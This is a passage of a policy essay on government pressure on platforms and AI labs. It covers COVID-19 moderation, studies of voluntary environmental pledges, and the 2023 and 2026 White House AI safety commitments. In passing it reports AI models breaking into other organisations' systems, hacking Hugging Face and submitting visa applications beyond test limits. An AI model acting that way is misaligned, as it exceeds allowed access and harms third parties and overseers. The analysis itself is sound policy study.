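| May | Escalating penalties for Facebook users who repeatedly posted misinformation | Declined some proposals at first, then extended penalties to individual accounts |
| July–August | "Much, much more" aggressive action from the platforms | Facebook strengthened demotions and stopped recommending pages linked to accounts it had removed |
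| September | Tighter limits on vaccine content at YouTube | Sent the White House a draft policy for comment, then adopted a stricter policy |

Officials sometimes followed these requests with hints of punishment. In March Slavitt told Facebook that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In May the press secretary, Jen Psaki, urged platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, mentioned President Biden's support for "a robust anti-trust program". On 16 July Biden said platforms were "killing people". Four days later another official said the White House was reviewing Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over their users' posts.

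Facebook had reason to take this seriously, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had once called a possible antitrust suit an "existential" threat. The day after Biden's remark, the company asked officials how to "get back to a good place" with the White House.

### Whether the pressure caused the changes

The *Murthy* majority's main example of a platform acting for its own reasons was Facebook, which decided in early February 2021 to expand its COVID-19 rules and announced the decision before White House officials began contacting the company.

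Facebook's internal emails complicate that example. The wider rules covered the claim that the virus was man-made. In June 2021 an employee told Zuckerberg that Facebook had begun removing claims of a laboratory leak in February because of public pressure and "tense conversations with the new Administration". The employee wrote this four months after the change and may have confused the order of events. But another employee gave a similar explanation in July and added, "We shouldn't have done it."

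The evidence about August 2021 is stronger. According to an internal email, Facebook's leaders had asked for more aggressive options, a request "stemming from the continued criticism of our approach" by the Biden administration. Nick Clegg, the executive in charge of global affairs, had already urged colleagues to be responsive because of the "bigger fish we have to fry" with the administration. Committee staff say the "bigger fish" included rules on data flows. An Amazon employee likewise attributed the company's new policy on books to the administration's criticism.

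The House Judiciary Committee staff were making a political case and chose which emails to highlight. Even so, employees' messages to each other at the time are better evidence of a company's motives than its later public statements. The Cato Institute found that the emails challenged both conservatives' and the government's views of the platforms.

Zuckerberg wrote in a letter to the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, on 26 August 2024 that senior officials had pressed Meta, Facebook's parent company, for months to censor some COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not objecting more openly, but said the decisions had been Meta's own.

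The letter matches the emails on the main facts, but Zuckerberg wrote it under pressure. The committee had threatened to hold him in contempt of Congress, and a presidential election was ten weeks away, so his company had reason to placate Republicans, as it had tried to placate Democrats in 2021.

### How often the companies complied

Nobody has a complete count of officials' requests and the companies' responses. One of the few figures comes from Elvis Chan, an FBI agent who dealt with the platforms. He testified in the lawsuit that they took down about half of the election posts the bureau flagged. That figure does not isolate the effect of pressure, because many of the posts broke the platforms' rules and the companies might have removed them no matter who complained.

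The lower courts made compliance look more automatic than it was. The trial judge cited a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter. The Supreme Court majority checked the underlying emails, which did not concern COVID-19, and found that a White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter. Twitter had replied by telling the official about a portal for reporting similar problems.

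Lakier concludes that the COVID-19 campaign worked less well than earlier ones. In the 1950s, booksellers and cinemas complied almost completely with requests from police and prosecutors, who rarely had to bring a case. In 1971 the FCC warned radio stations about songs that seemed to promote drugs, and its staff later circulated a list of 22. Stations across the country dropped them, and some stopped playing certain artists altogether.

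The difference is surprising because a platform can delete a post as easily as a radio station can drop a song. Lakier tentatively attributes it to the platforms being larger and more powerful than the earlier targets. Facebook argued with the White House for months, which a local bookseller could hardly have done with the police.

But counting refusals understates what officials achieved. Facebook refused one request when it kept a meme online, but its change to the rules on demotion affected a vast number of posts that no official had ever seen. The committee's staff called the campaign largely successful because they looked at policies, while Lakier emphasises the many requests that platforms rejected. The two findings are compatible, but the changes to general rules matter more for predicting what a company will do under pressure.

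### What lasted, and what it achieved

Facebook dropped its rule on the laboratory-leak theory in May 2021, less than four months after adopting it. Committee staff say the company had realised that the White House cared more about vaccines. A better reason to drop the rule was that the question was plainly still open, since Biden ordered a new intelligence review of the virus's origins that same month. Zuckerberg told colleagues that when the company compromised its standards under pressure from an administration "in either direction, we'll often regret it later".

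The vaccine rules lasted longer. Government contacts with the platforms had become much less frequent by 2022, but Facebook was still restricting vaccine posts in early 2023. Twitter had stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rules in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta ended its own rules in June 2023 in the United States and other countries that had lifted their health emergencies. Since those emergencies had ended, Meta's decision is not a sign that its rules were only for show.

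It is less clear that the rules reduced the harm they were meant to prevent. In *The Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Policies and Architecture during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), David Broniatowski and colleagues found that Facebook had removed a good deal of anti-vaccine content without lowering overall engagement with it. People who wanted such content could find it elsewhere on the site. Facebook had changed its conduct, but the changes may have done little for public health.

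Meta's larger reversal came on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, when it announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and stopped using automated systems to search for less serious violations. Trump had earlier threatened Zuckerberg with prison. When a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump said it "probably" was.

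Zuckerberg presented the changes as a return to free expression, and he may have been sincere, given his private misgivings in 2021. But besides undoing what the Biden White House had asked for, Meta gave up a fact-checking programme it had started in 2016, more than four years before that White House began pressing the company.

### When the agencies stopped calling

The lawsuit interrupted useful contacts along with the disputed ones. On 4 July 2023 the trial judge barred many federal officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. The order made exceptions for warnings about crime, threats to national security and foreign interference in elections. The next day the State Department nevertheless cancelled a regular meeting with Facebook. Meta reported in November that in July the federal government had paused sharing information about foreign election interference.

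The agencies were being cautious. Lower courts were asking whether officials had "significantly encouraged" a platform's decisions, and an agency lawyer could not be sure which emails a judge would later count as such encouragement, so saying nothing was safer. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in October 2023, but the FBI resumed some of its contacts only in early 2024.

In 2024 the FBI also adopted written guidance for these contacts. Its staff were to share information about foreign influence only when they had specific and credible facts linking it to a foreign government or someone acting for one. They also had to make clear that the company was free to decide what to do and would not suffer for its choice. The guidance improved on a disclaimer alone because it also limited what the FBI could raise. But it did little to ensure that the contacts would continue. In February 2025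 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence.

### The case for letting officials complain

Daphne Keller, a scholar of platform regulation and former Google lawyer, argues in *Six Things About Jawboning* (2023) that officials should be able to "yell at" platforms, even in harsh and foreboding language, without violating the First Amendment. Lakier quotes Keller's argument that voters elect politicians to pursue stated goals, and that it would be "perverse and undemocratic" if winning office meant losing the right to speak up for those goals.

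This argument works well for the Surgeon General's public advisory of July 2021, which asked platforms to redesign their algorithms and gave reasons that anyone could challenge. It also covers Biden's "killing people" remark, even though Facebook thought it unfair. It works less well for Slavitt's private message about "options", because voters could not judge a demand they never saw, and the message gave Facebook a reason to comply whether or not the demand was wise.

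Volokh cites a 1991 appeals court decision in which the court reasoned that officials "might be virtually immobilized" if every official criticism of private speech violated the Constitution. The agencies' silence in 2023 suggests that this fear was realistic.

The law professor Evelyn Douek is more concerned with the long-term effects of such campaigns. *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation* (2025) describes how platforms' moderation of medical claims became one of the biggest political controversies of the period. Meta's later history fits the "perverse effects" in Douek's title. Officials wanted platforms to moderate more, and for a while they did. But the pressure also gave opponents grounds to treat moderation itself as government censorship, even where companies had chosen it themselves, and by 2025 fact-checking was a political risk for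 platforms.

### What carries over to AI labs

Facebook yielded to government pressure over vaccine posts partly because it wanted the government's help on unrelated matters. An AI lab that needs an export licence or a defence contract has a similar reason to comply. A lab that adopts a safety measure for that reason may abandon it when the administration changes. If voters come to see pre-release testing as one party's project, a lab may drop even the tests it designed for itself.

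An interruption like the one in 2023 could do more damage in AI. A platform that misses a warning about a foreign propaganda account can remove the account later, but a lab that does not hear from government experts about a dangerous capability may release the model. If the lab publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

Content moderation is a poor guide to how hard AI labs will resist government pressure. Platforms make millions of small decisions about other people's posts and can reverse most of them within minutes, whereas labs make only a few major release decisions, each about their own main product. Holding a model back for a month can cost a lab a great deal of money, which makes its position closer to that of the steel companies of 1962 than to that of a radio station dropping 22 songs. Making a model refuse questions on one more subject costs much less. By Lakier's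 reasoning about costs, officials should find it easier to change what a model says than to delay its release, although a delay may matter more for safety.

The two kinds of decision also differ in whom a mistake harms. When Facebook wrongly removed posts about the virus's origins, it silenced people on a question of great public importance. If a lab wrongly releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, patients who have never used the model could be hurt. That gives officials a stronger reason to speak up about a model than about a social media post.

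Officials can also support some AI safety requests with better evidence than anyone had about the origin of COVID-19, which no test could settle in February 2021. A government expert who says that a jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards can give the lab the prompt, and the lab's engineers can test it the same day.

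## Whether threats make companies keep their promises: evidence from other industries

Facebook's internal emails help explain why one company changed its rules, but nobody can know what it would have done without pressure from officials. Environmental policy allows a better comparison because governments have made hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluting companies, more than 300 in the European Union and around 200 in the United States (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*). Researchers could compare companies by whether they signed and whether they acted under threat, and could check their promises against measured pollution.

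### The case for pressure

The argument that threats improve conduct has four premises:

1. Companies dislike regulation and will accept some cost to avoid it.
2. They can often avoid it by improving their conduct before a law passes.
3. In a new industry, officials know too little to write a good rule, and a bad rule is hard to remove.
4. Officials can make an informal threat at once, and drop it when the facts change.

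If all four are true, a credible threat gets better conduct sooner than a law would.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of the first two premises. People who want a regulation have to organise and lobby for it, which takes time and money. Companies can therefore keep them from lobbying by giving them part of what they want in advance.

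Suppose a pollution rule would be worth $30 million to the people who live near some factories, but campaigning for it would cost them $10 million, leaving a net gain of $20 million. If the companies voluntarily clean up enough to be worth $21 million to the residents, the rule would add only $9 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the residents don't campaign. They are $1 million better off than if they had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid a stricter rule. Maxwell and colleagues set out the conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the cost of influencing policy is included.

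The same arithmetic shows why the threat has to be credible. If the campaign would cost the residents $25 million, a clean-up worth $6 million is enough to prevent it. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), Lyon added the gloomier possibility that governments may offer voluntary agreements because political opposition has made an environmental tax infeasible. In that case the agreement is a weak substitute, and companies have little reason to fear anything tougher. Labs could draw a similar conclusion from Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive AI safety law, although officials can also threaten them with the loss of contracts or export licences.

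Maxwell and colleagues used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less toxic pollution. Researchers have reported that threats change companies' behaviour in many other settings. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, cites work on British utility prices, hedge funds and the Swedish textile industry, which committed to reducing its use of certain chemicals. Such commitments reduce chemical use only if companies keep them, however.

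The law professor Tim Wu defends the third and fourth premises in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argues that threats work best under "high uncertainty", such as the period after a new technology is invented, and are much harder to justify in a settled industry. An agency that writes a rule too early may be stuck for years with a law based on poor information, while companies wait for the courts to review it. If the agency does nothing, the public has no say while the industry takes shape. A threat lets the agency influence companies without committing itself to a rule.

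One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company settled in 2005, paying $15,000 without admitting that it had done anything wrong or that the FCC had authority over the matter.

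Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, objects that Wu offers a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or start a rulemaking and abandon it if it proves unnecessary, and the law already provides for emergency rules. Threats also let officials exceed their powers. Courts later ruled repeatedly that the FCC had no authority to impose the kind of internet regulation Powell had announced.

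Brito is right that investigation is a third option, but it can be slow. The FCC took three years after Powell's speech to open an inquiry into whether it could enforce such principles, and a lab can release several generations of models in that time. The warning letters that the Federal Trade Commission sent to 78 retailers in January 2010 are a more troubling example for Wu. The agency suspected that clothes labelled as bamboo were rayon, but Brito found nothing in the letter to suggest that it had evidence against the recipients. Wu considers private warnings especially useful when an agency does not know the facts, because a letter can stop the activity. But an agency that does not know whether there is a problem will also struggle to tell whether its letter has solved it.

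### The case against pressure

The opposing argument starts from the same dislike of regulation and has five premises:

1. A threatened company wants the threat to end as cheaply as possible.
2. The threat ends when the officials are satisfied.
3. Officials who cannot inspect the company have to judge it by what they can see from outside.
4. The measures that are easiest to see are often not the ones that reduce the risk most.
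5. Visible measures take money and staff that the company would otherwise have spent on effective ones.

The first four premises predict symbolic commitments. With the fifth, the argument predicts that pressure leaves the public less safe than before.

Sociologists have studied the milder outcome, which they call "decoupling", since the 1970s. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe research on hospitals that adopted a quality management system. Early adopters wanted to run more efficiently, while later ones mainly wanted to look legitimate.

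The two arguments differ most on what outsiders can see. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, a clean-up keeps residents out of politics because they benefit from it and know that they do. If residents could not tell a real clean-up from a fake one, companies could keep them out of politics with a fake. Madison River's compliance was easy to check, since a customer could tell whether an internet call went through. But Wu's case for threats is meant for industries where the facts are unclear, and those are often where officials find it hardest to recognise a sham.

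### Factories under the Clean Air Act

The best test of these arguments is *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), which uses data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The Stanford Social Innovation Review, which interviewed Short about the research, reports that it covered hundreds of facilities.

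Companies made these commitments under the Audit Policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under this policy, the EPA can reduce or waive some penalties for a company that reports its own violation and commits to regulating itself from then on. Self-regulation means setting up internal procedures, beyond those the law requires, to find and prevent violations. Because a company can easily write a compliance manual and ignore it, Short and Toffel looked at whether the facilities' compliance practices and results improved after the promise.

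Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies that began regulating themselves only after the EPA had said it would punish them did not improve their compliance. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

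Short's explanation is that a threat changes how a company thinks about its promise, from a matter of honesty to a cat-and-mouse game with the regulator. Self-regulation depends on employees looking for problems that no inspector has found, and they have little reason to look if the aim is only to avoid punishment. James Salzman, a law professor who once managed environmental affairs in Europe for the manufacturer S.C. Johnson, told the *Review* that an internal audit needs the support of senior managers, who are less likely to give it "at gunpoint".

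These findings support the third premise of the case against pressure, since inspection strongly affected whether companies kept their promises. They also count against the simplest version of the case for pressure, that a bigger threat always produces better conduct. But they do not show that companies behave well when nobody can punish them. Every facility in the study, including those that had volunteered without a specific threat, was subject to a law with inspectors and penalties. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

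Threats made to obtain a promise also differ from penalties for breaking one. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which cover the management of quality and environmental impact. How far the companies chose to comply in practice depended partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers. Even a company that had willingly obtained its certificate was more likely to follow the standard if it expected consequences for ignoring it. Salzman likewise told the *Review* that there is plenty of evidence that "big sticks" improve compliance with the law.

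This suggests that the timing of a threat matters when officials deal with a lab. The lab is more likely to keep a promise that it makes freely and that somebody then checks than one that officials extract with a threat and never check.

### Power companies and the Climate Challenge

Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied an agreement that had no penalties. In the early 1990s, President Bill Clinton's administration was considering limits on greenhouse gas emissions, with permits that companies could trade. Electric utilities were among the largest emitters and wanted to prevent this. Their trade association helped create the Climate Challenge, a voluntary agreement with the Department of Energy that ran from 1995 to 2000. The department advertised that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation", which is the bargain in the model by Maxwell and colleagues.

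Each member chose its own targets for the year 2000, reported on its progress annually and met periodically with the department. The programme set no limit on anyone's emissions. Members paid no penalty for missing their targets and could leave at any time.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho examined 132 large utilities that generated 61 per cent of US electricity. They counted 62 as early joiners because these utilities had helped negotiate the rules and then signed at a ceremony in March 1995, attended by Vice President Al Gore. Another 21 joined later, and 49 stayed out. The outcome was each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

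| Group | Utilities | Estimated difference from non-members, in tons of CO2 per megawatt-hour | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 83 | −0.055 | 0.152 |
| Early joiners | 62 | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | 21 | +0.194 | 0.223 |

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and a difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. Only the difference for early joiners is larger than that. Members as a whole did no better than utilities that had promised nothing, and an earlier study of 50 large utilities found the same for the programme's first years.

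The late joiners are a good example of symbolic commitment. Before the programme began, they had invested less in controlling air pollution than either the early joiners or the utilities that never joined. They also had reason to think nobody would notice if they did little. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had already pledged cuts equal to 45 per cent of what the United States had promised at the 1992 world environmental summit, so the programme looked like a success whatever the late joiners did.

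Outsiders sometimes judged utilities by whether they had joined the Climate Challenge. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit, named Virginia Power as one of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined the programme and had no formal environmental policy. A utility could fix both failings without closing any coal plants. Short suggests that activists can help monitor companies, but this works only if they check emissions as well as membership.

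Pressure still played a part in the better results. The early joiners, which appeared to cut their emissions, were the utilities that faced the most political pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental bills, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the largest sellers in their state.

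This study measured a different kind of pressure from Short and Toffel's, so the two findings may not conflict. A utility in a state with green politicians could expect stricter rules in the years ahead, and it could respond in whatever way suited it. A factory that the EPA had threatened faced a particular penalty and could avoid it by promising to reform. The expectation of stricter rules gives a company a lasting reason to change its business, while the threat of a penalty may lose its force as soon as the company has promised to reform. Maxwell and colleagues also found their effect among companies that could expect stricter rules.

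The evidence is much weaker for the fifth premise of the case against, that visible measures displace effective ones. The late joiners' emissions were somewhat higher than those of non-members, but the difference could be due to chance. Short and Toffel's threatened companies failed to improve, which is different from getting worse. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* says at one point that overt threats decrease compliance, but the result it then describes is a lack of improvement. Both studies suggest that a hollow promise usually wastes an opportunity, but they don't establish that it makes a company more dangerous. It could do so indirectly by persuading legislators that no law is needed.

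### Did the pressure cause the difference?

Some of the difference that Short and Toffel found may reflect the kind of company that attracts threats, because companies are not assigned to these groups at random. A company that volunteers before anyone threatens it may have honest managers and good engineers, and would probably have complied anyway. The EPA is also likely to threaten companies it already distrusts. Short and Toffel treated a poor compliance record as a separate factor, which helps, but a record does not capture everything a regulator knows about a company or everything its managers intend.

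Short and Toffel found that heavily inspected plants were more likely to keep their commitments. This result is harder to dismiss because regulators have good reason to visit the plants that worry them most, which should make heavily inspected plants look worse than others.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho tried to separate the effect of membership from the hidden qualities that lead a company to sign up. They first used facts about each utility, such as its size and its state's politics, to estimate how likely it was to join early, join late or stay out. They then compared emissions using these probabilities in place of the utilities' actual decisions.

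The method works only if some of those facts influence whether a utility joins but don't otherwise affect its emissions, which is doubtful here. A state that elects green politicians probably also has policies that push its utilities to pollute less, whether or not they join the programme. The second stage also compares utilities' emission levels during the programme without subtracting their earlier levels. It adjusts for how much each utility relied on fossil fuel and had spent on pollution controls, but a utility that was already cleaner in 1994 for some other reason could still look as if the Climate Challenge had improved it.

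The size of the estimated effect is another reason for caution. Delmas and Montes-Sancho's model predicts that an average utility emitting 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 would emit 0.204 tons in 2000 if it joined early, a fall of 70 per cent. They report a decrease of 14.1 per cent, which matches that fall spread evenly over five years. No ordinary power company could cut its emissions rate by 70 per cent that quickly without replacing most of its plants. The finding that early and late joiners behaved differently is believable and agrees with the research on hospitals, but the estimated size of the effect should not be taken literally.

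The finding that Climate Challenge members as a whole did not clearly outperform other utilities is more reliable. Cleaner companies have more to gain from joining a voluntary programme that credits past efforts, so members would normally look better than non-members even if the programme had no effect. The Climate Challenge held out the prospect of such credit, since the Department of Energy had hinted that early cuts might count towards future requirements.

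### From measurable pollution to AI risk

A power station emits carbon dioxide whenever it burns coal, so inspectors can learn a lot about its performance from one year of readings. The AI risks that worry officials most are rare disasters, such as a model helping someone to make a dangerous virus. If no disaster happens for a year, the lab's safeguards may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried to cause one. The Clean Air Act also defined what counted as a violation, while the officials who ask labs for safety measures often have no agreed standard to apply.

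Some AI safeguards are closer to the environmental case. For example, government experts can measure how often a jailbreak gets past a safety classifier and repeat the test after the lab says it has fixed the problem. Short and Toffel's result on inspection probably carries over fairly well to these safeguards. However, a lab that knows the test questions can prepare its model for them and leave it weak against others, a problem that doesn't arise when inspectors measure a smokestack's emissions. Inspectors of AI models therefore need to keep some of their tests secret and change them often.

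Outsiders find it much harder to check other measures, such as whether a lab's safety staff can really stop a launch. The fourth premise of the case against pressure is most plausible for these measures. An official can quickly see how long a safety framework is, but would need months inside the company to learn whether anyone follows it. CAISI has a small budget and no power to stop a release, so it is poorly placed to do that. Labs are therefore watched much less closely than the factories that kept their promises.

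There are also far fewer labs than factories or power companies. Only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, too few for a comparison like the one between 62 early joiners and 49 outsiders. The small number has one advantage, which is that a leading lab cannot go unnoticed the way a late joiner to the Climate Challenge could among dozens of other members. The leading labs are similar in size and visibility to the utilities that joined early. This is mildly encouraging about whether they will keep their promises, but less encouraging about smaller companies that sign later.

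In their Clean Air Act study, Short and Toffel found that companies with bad compliance records were the least likely to keep a promise to police themselves. This is the most awkward finding for officials who rely on pressure, because a lab with a bad safety record is the natural target for a threat and will often respond with such a promise. The labs that most need to change are therefore also the ones officials have least reason to trust without inspection.

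## Pledges signed at the White House, 2023 and 2026

Leading AI companies signed safety pledges with the White House under President Joe Biden in 2023 and President Donald Trump in 2026. Neither pledge provided for government inspection, although Short and Toffel found that factories were more likely to keep such promises when regulators watched them closely.

### Eight promises to the Biden administration

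In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Officials presented the commitments as the companies' own choice, but also promised to keep reminding them of their responsibilities and to "take decisive action". That warning had some substance, since Biden later issued an executive order on AI that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts among the world's mandatory measures. The first signatories had reason to expect rules, as did the power companies that joined the Climate Challenge.

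The companies made eight promises:

1. To have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks (a practice called "red-teaming").
2. To share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get past safeguards, with governments and other companies.
3. To protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models.
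4. To reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. To develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images.
6. To publish reports on their models' capabilities, limits and safety.
7. To study risks to society and empower their trust and safety teams.
8. To apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education about it.

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company like Adobe would have promised very little, because it might never have built a model more powerful than all others in the industry. All the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

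### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the White House document. For the promise on risks to society, for example, they asked whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. They searched what the 16 companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator they found enough evidence it had met.

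The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent (four indicators). Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of the gap. The six companies that scored 60 per cent or more were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

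Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, much as early joiners outperformed late ones in the Climate Challenge. In both cases, joining early may not have caused the better results. The first group of AI companies to sign included the largest developers, which probably had more safety work to publish whether or not they signed.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, a serious gap because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other eleven companies scored zero. Some of those zeros are less alarming because several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. This does not apply to Meta, a major developer. Meta made the weights of its main models freely available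 at the time, but the pledge also covered weights it had not yet released.

### What the scores can miss

Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A score of zero therefore means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and the company may have kept its promise in private. Private compliance is most likely for the security of model weights, because publishing details of a lab's defences would help attackers. A lab may also be unable to reveal what it has told a government in confidence. The 17 per cent figure is good evidence that companies said little about protecting weights, but much weaker evidence that they protected them badly.

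The scores can also overstate how careful a company is. A yes-or-no indicator for outside red-teaming gives the same score to a month of hard testing and an afternoon's, whether or not anyone acted on the results. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had disregarded staff warnings about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That was well after the scoring period, so it does not prove that OpenAI's 83 per cent was wrong when Wang and colleagues calculated it, but it shows that a high score for published policies is little guarantee of later conduct.

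The scores also cannot measure what the pledge changed, because some of the companies may already have been doing these things. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of any future pledge publish a report after six months, partly to clarify whether they have done anything because of the pledge.

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, but the companies' commitments are still formally in place. The White House never created a way to monitor them. New laws may have replaced parts of the commitments. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that recent laws in California, New York and the European Union generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks. A company could argue that its promises were meant to last only until such laws took effect, and that some have therefore expired.

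### The Accord of September 2026

The second pledge came after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed accidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems or otherwise went beyond the limits of a test. On 21 September more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, in a declaration the United States did not sign.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea for the pledge after talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft and that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, gathered support for it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. This is unusual for jawboning, because a company whose conduct was in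 question wrote much of the request.

The resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) has fewer than 400 words. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of them. Each company that trains and deploys advanced models is to have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".
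2. **An internal team** with the power to make sure the controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from the other three groups and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. They accepted that it might one day "make sense to codify these steps" in law, and committed to the controls whether or not the law required them.

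Sundar Pichai signed the 2026 pledge for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed. Of the six companies, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the lunch but did not sign the new pledge.

The Accord contains no penalty, and in September it had no timetable either. Trump called it "morally binding". The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" But he thought that companies could not just ignore such a code, especially while calls for regulation were growing louder (AFP, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). Signing still makes it harder for a lab to claim later that outside audits are unnecessary or impossible.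 A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the Accord might also face a claim for deceiving its customers, although nobody has yet tested that.

### What officials offered and what they threatened

No published account describes a threat against a company that refused to sign, or an explicit bargain with those that signed. But the companies could see what they stood to gain. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said he would not support "guardrails", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also predicted that data centres would become "very popular", and said the executives had agreed to win over nearby communities by supporting local schools or reducing energy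 costs.

In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, companies offer voluntary improvements to prevent a law they fear. This suggests that the Accord should be weak. Trump opposed federal AI legislation, Congress was deadlocked, and Johnson told reporters that an earlier House report on AI policy had been "rendered obsolete". The companies therefore had little reason to fear a federal law, and the sentence about codifying the Accord was too vague to change that.

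Officials became sterner in October after an Anthropic test model, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, warned all AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). They did not specify the consequences. But one vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the FTC and another, Emil Michael, is an under secretary at the Pentagon, so investigations and lost contracts were obvious possibilities. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

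### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the task force met the six signatories. SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns. The White House then published the Accord's first dates, which Stan lists.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
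| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

These dates make the pledge easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But a company can set up or announce most of the items without making a model any safer, and the wording is loosest where the Accord could matter most. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet, and they need to produce only a timetable for technical controls by the end of December.

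The order is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards. An auditor hired early could help a lab write good standards, but would then be assessing rules it had helped write. Either way, the standards are "internal", so each company sets its own minimum.

The task force's deadlines may be more effective than their wording suggests. It has 120 days from its October meeting, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, and the companies have to show progress about two weeks before then. At least until February, a company that wants the government to stay with self-policing therefore has a good reason to meet the deadlines.

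### Auditors under Illinois law

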